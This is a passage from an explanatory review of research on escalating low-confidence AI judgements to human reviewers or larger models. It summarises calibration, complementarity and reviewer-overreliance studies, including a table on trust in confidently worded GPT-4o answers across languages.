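Of those 869 cases, 49 were risky, meaning that the next day's costs would push the profit margin below the permitted minimum. The salesperson's 295 decisions included 23 of the risky cases, compared with about 17 in a random selection of the same size. The model also chose to escalate 53 decisions to the manager, 11 of them risky. By reviewing these 348 decisions, people would have seen 34 of the 49 risky cases, compared with about 20 if the decisions had been chosen at random.

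But whether a quote was risky depended on the next day's costs, which the salesperson wouldn't have known either. People could therefore have caught at most the 34, and even an attentive salesperson might have approved many of them without recognising the risk.

The same model's stated confidence was less well calibrated than its token probabilities, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.125 against 0.016, and it also ranked errors less well. The second model rarely changed a decision, so Liu and Du suggest the system could skip it and pass doubtful cases straight to the salesperson.

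### Student answers that went to a larger model

Passing doubtful cases to people is an old practice in education. Burleigh (2026) recounts in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* that the Intelligent Essay Assessor, an automated marking program, sent essays to human raters when its confidence in scoring them accurately was low.

In Burleigh's system, a small model judged whether a student's conversation about a mathematics problem showed understanding of a particular point, and stated its confidence. The system sent doubtful judgements to a larger model. Three experts had already marked all 2,100 judgements, but no person handled the doubtful ones during the test.

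Cohen's kappa measured the system's agreement with the experts' majority, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Claude Haiku 4.5 alone scored 0.783, and the larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.819. Passing Haiku's least confident 7% of judgements to Opus raised the score to 0.802, which closed about half the gap between the two models. Passing on a random 7% would have closed roughly 7% of it. The paper doesn't report how many of the judgements passed on were wrong.

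Other pairs of models needed very different amounts of checking. GPT-5.4 nano tended to understate its confidence, and its best threshold sent 47% of judgements to the larger model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used only three confidence values, and no threshold made its system perform as well as the larger model.

Haiku's average confidence was 91% when the three experts agreed and 83% when they didn't. A human reviewer would therefore have received many of the cases on which experts disagree. Opus also did poorly on the judgements that Haiku passed to it, with a kappa of only 0.471.

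### Choosing which examples people label

Some systems use the model's uncertainty to decide where human work will help it most. In *Active-Prompt* (2023), the model answers each question in a collection several times, and people write worked solutions for the questions where its answers differ most. Those solutions then go into the prompt as examples for later questions, which avoids the expense of retraining a large model. *CoAnnotating* (2023) applies a similar idea to labelling data, giving people the items the model is uncertain about and letting the model label the rest.

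A review queue should be measured by the errors it catches, and a worked example by whether it improves the model's answers to other questions. If twenty errors have the same cause, they may all be worth correcting, but one worked solution might be enough to teach the model to avoid them.

But both uses miss errors that the model repeats in every sample. Nobody writes solutions for the questions it gets wrong this way, and when people and the model divide the labelling, its wrong labels go straight into the dataset.

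### What real people added

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used ratings from real people to test handing over judgements of factual accuracy when an AI's confidence was low. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the human raters' majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time. Using the human verdict wherever the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower raised accuracy to 89.3% and cut errors by about 13%. Handing over cases at random would have lowered accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points for every 10% of cases, because people were less accurate overall.

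The trigger worked because the AI's accuracy fell more than people's did on cases where the AI's confidence was low. It was less successful in a later test on a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues asked more than 420 people questions about general and expert knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. They applied the trigger after collecting the answers, using GPT-5-mini's stated confidence and thresholds chosen on separate questions.

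On 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer from people was right 49.9% of the time. The best rule for combining them reached 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the model alone, which is too small a gain to distinguish from chance. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule for when to use the people's answer could have reached 77.8%.

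The questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident were hard for people too. On 122 low-confidence questions, the model was right 37.7% of the time and unaided people 28.4%. Replacing all those answers with people's would have lowered overall accuracy by about 1.2 points. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen answers would have lowered it by at least 2.4 points, so choosing by low confidence was better than choosing at random.

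People could have helped most with detecting deception. They scored slightly higher than the model on one set of deception questions, and on two sets their errors overlapped less with the model's than on other kinds of questions. But the model's confidence had an AUROC of about 0.5 across the deception questions, so it couldn't identify the cases where people would have helped. The participants weren't specialists, and experts might have done much better, especially on the scientific questions.

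### What reviewers do with the model's answer and confidence

Reviewers usually see the model's answer before judging it, which can influence their verdict. Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with short explanations, on the questions where its confidence was low. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model was right but only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct. The suggestions mostly led people to accept right answers, but a review queue is meant to catch wrong ones.

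In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier experiments on checking AI answers and found signs of a similar habit. People seem to have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. If reviewers did the same with a queue of difficult questions, they would approve many answers without really checking them.

Better presentation may not be enough to prevent this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed an interface that showed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident in their decisions, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

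The wording of an answer also affects whether people check it. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, showed bilingual people difficult geography questions with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. The researchers combined how often people relied on strongly confident wording with how often GPT-4o was wrong when it used such wording on a separate set of exam questions:

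| Language | People relied on confident wording | GPT-4o wrong when confidently worded | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

The last column gives the estimated chance that someone relies on a confidently worded answer that is wrong. This estimate assumes that people can't tell right answers from wrong ones, which is reasonable here because they saw only the opening words.

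GPT-4o hedged more often in Japanese than in English, but the same bilingual people were more likely to rely on a hedged reply when it was in Japanese, so the extra hedging had less effect. Rathi and colleagues also cite evidence that people rely even more on replies without any expression of certainty than on confident ones. Removing phrases such as "I'm certain" would therefore not necessarily make people more careful.

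For a review queue, this suggests hiding the confidence score and any confident phrases until reviewers have formed their own view. A low score might prompt a closer look, but a score of 95% on an answer chosen for a random audit could discourage the reviewer from checking it. None of these experiments gave reviewers the same queue with and without the score, so the size of either effect is unknown.

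Ordinary review records won't show it either. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that you can't tell from a record of approvals and rejections whether reviewers checked the answers carefully or approved them without really checking. An organisation could find out by adding some answers it already knows to be wrong to the queue, hiding the score on half of them, and counting how many its reviewers reject in each half.
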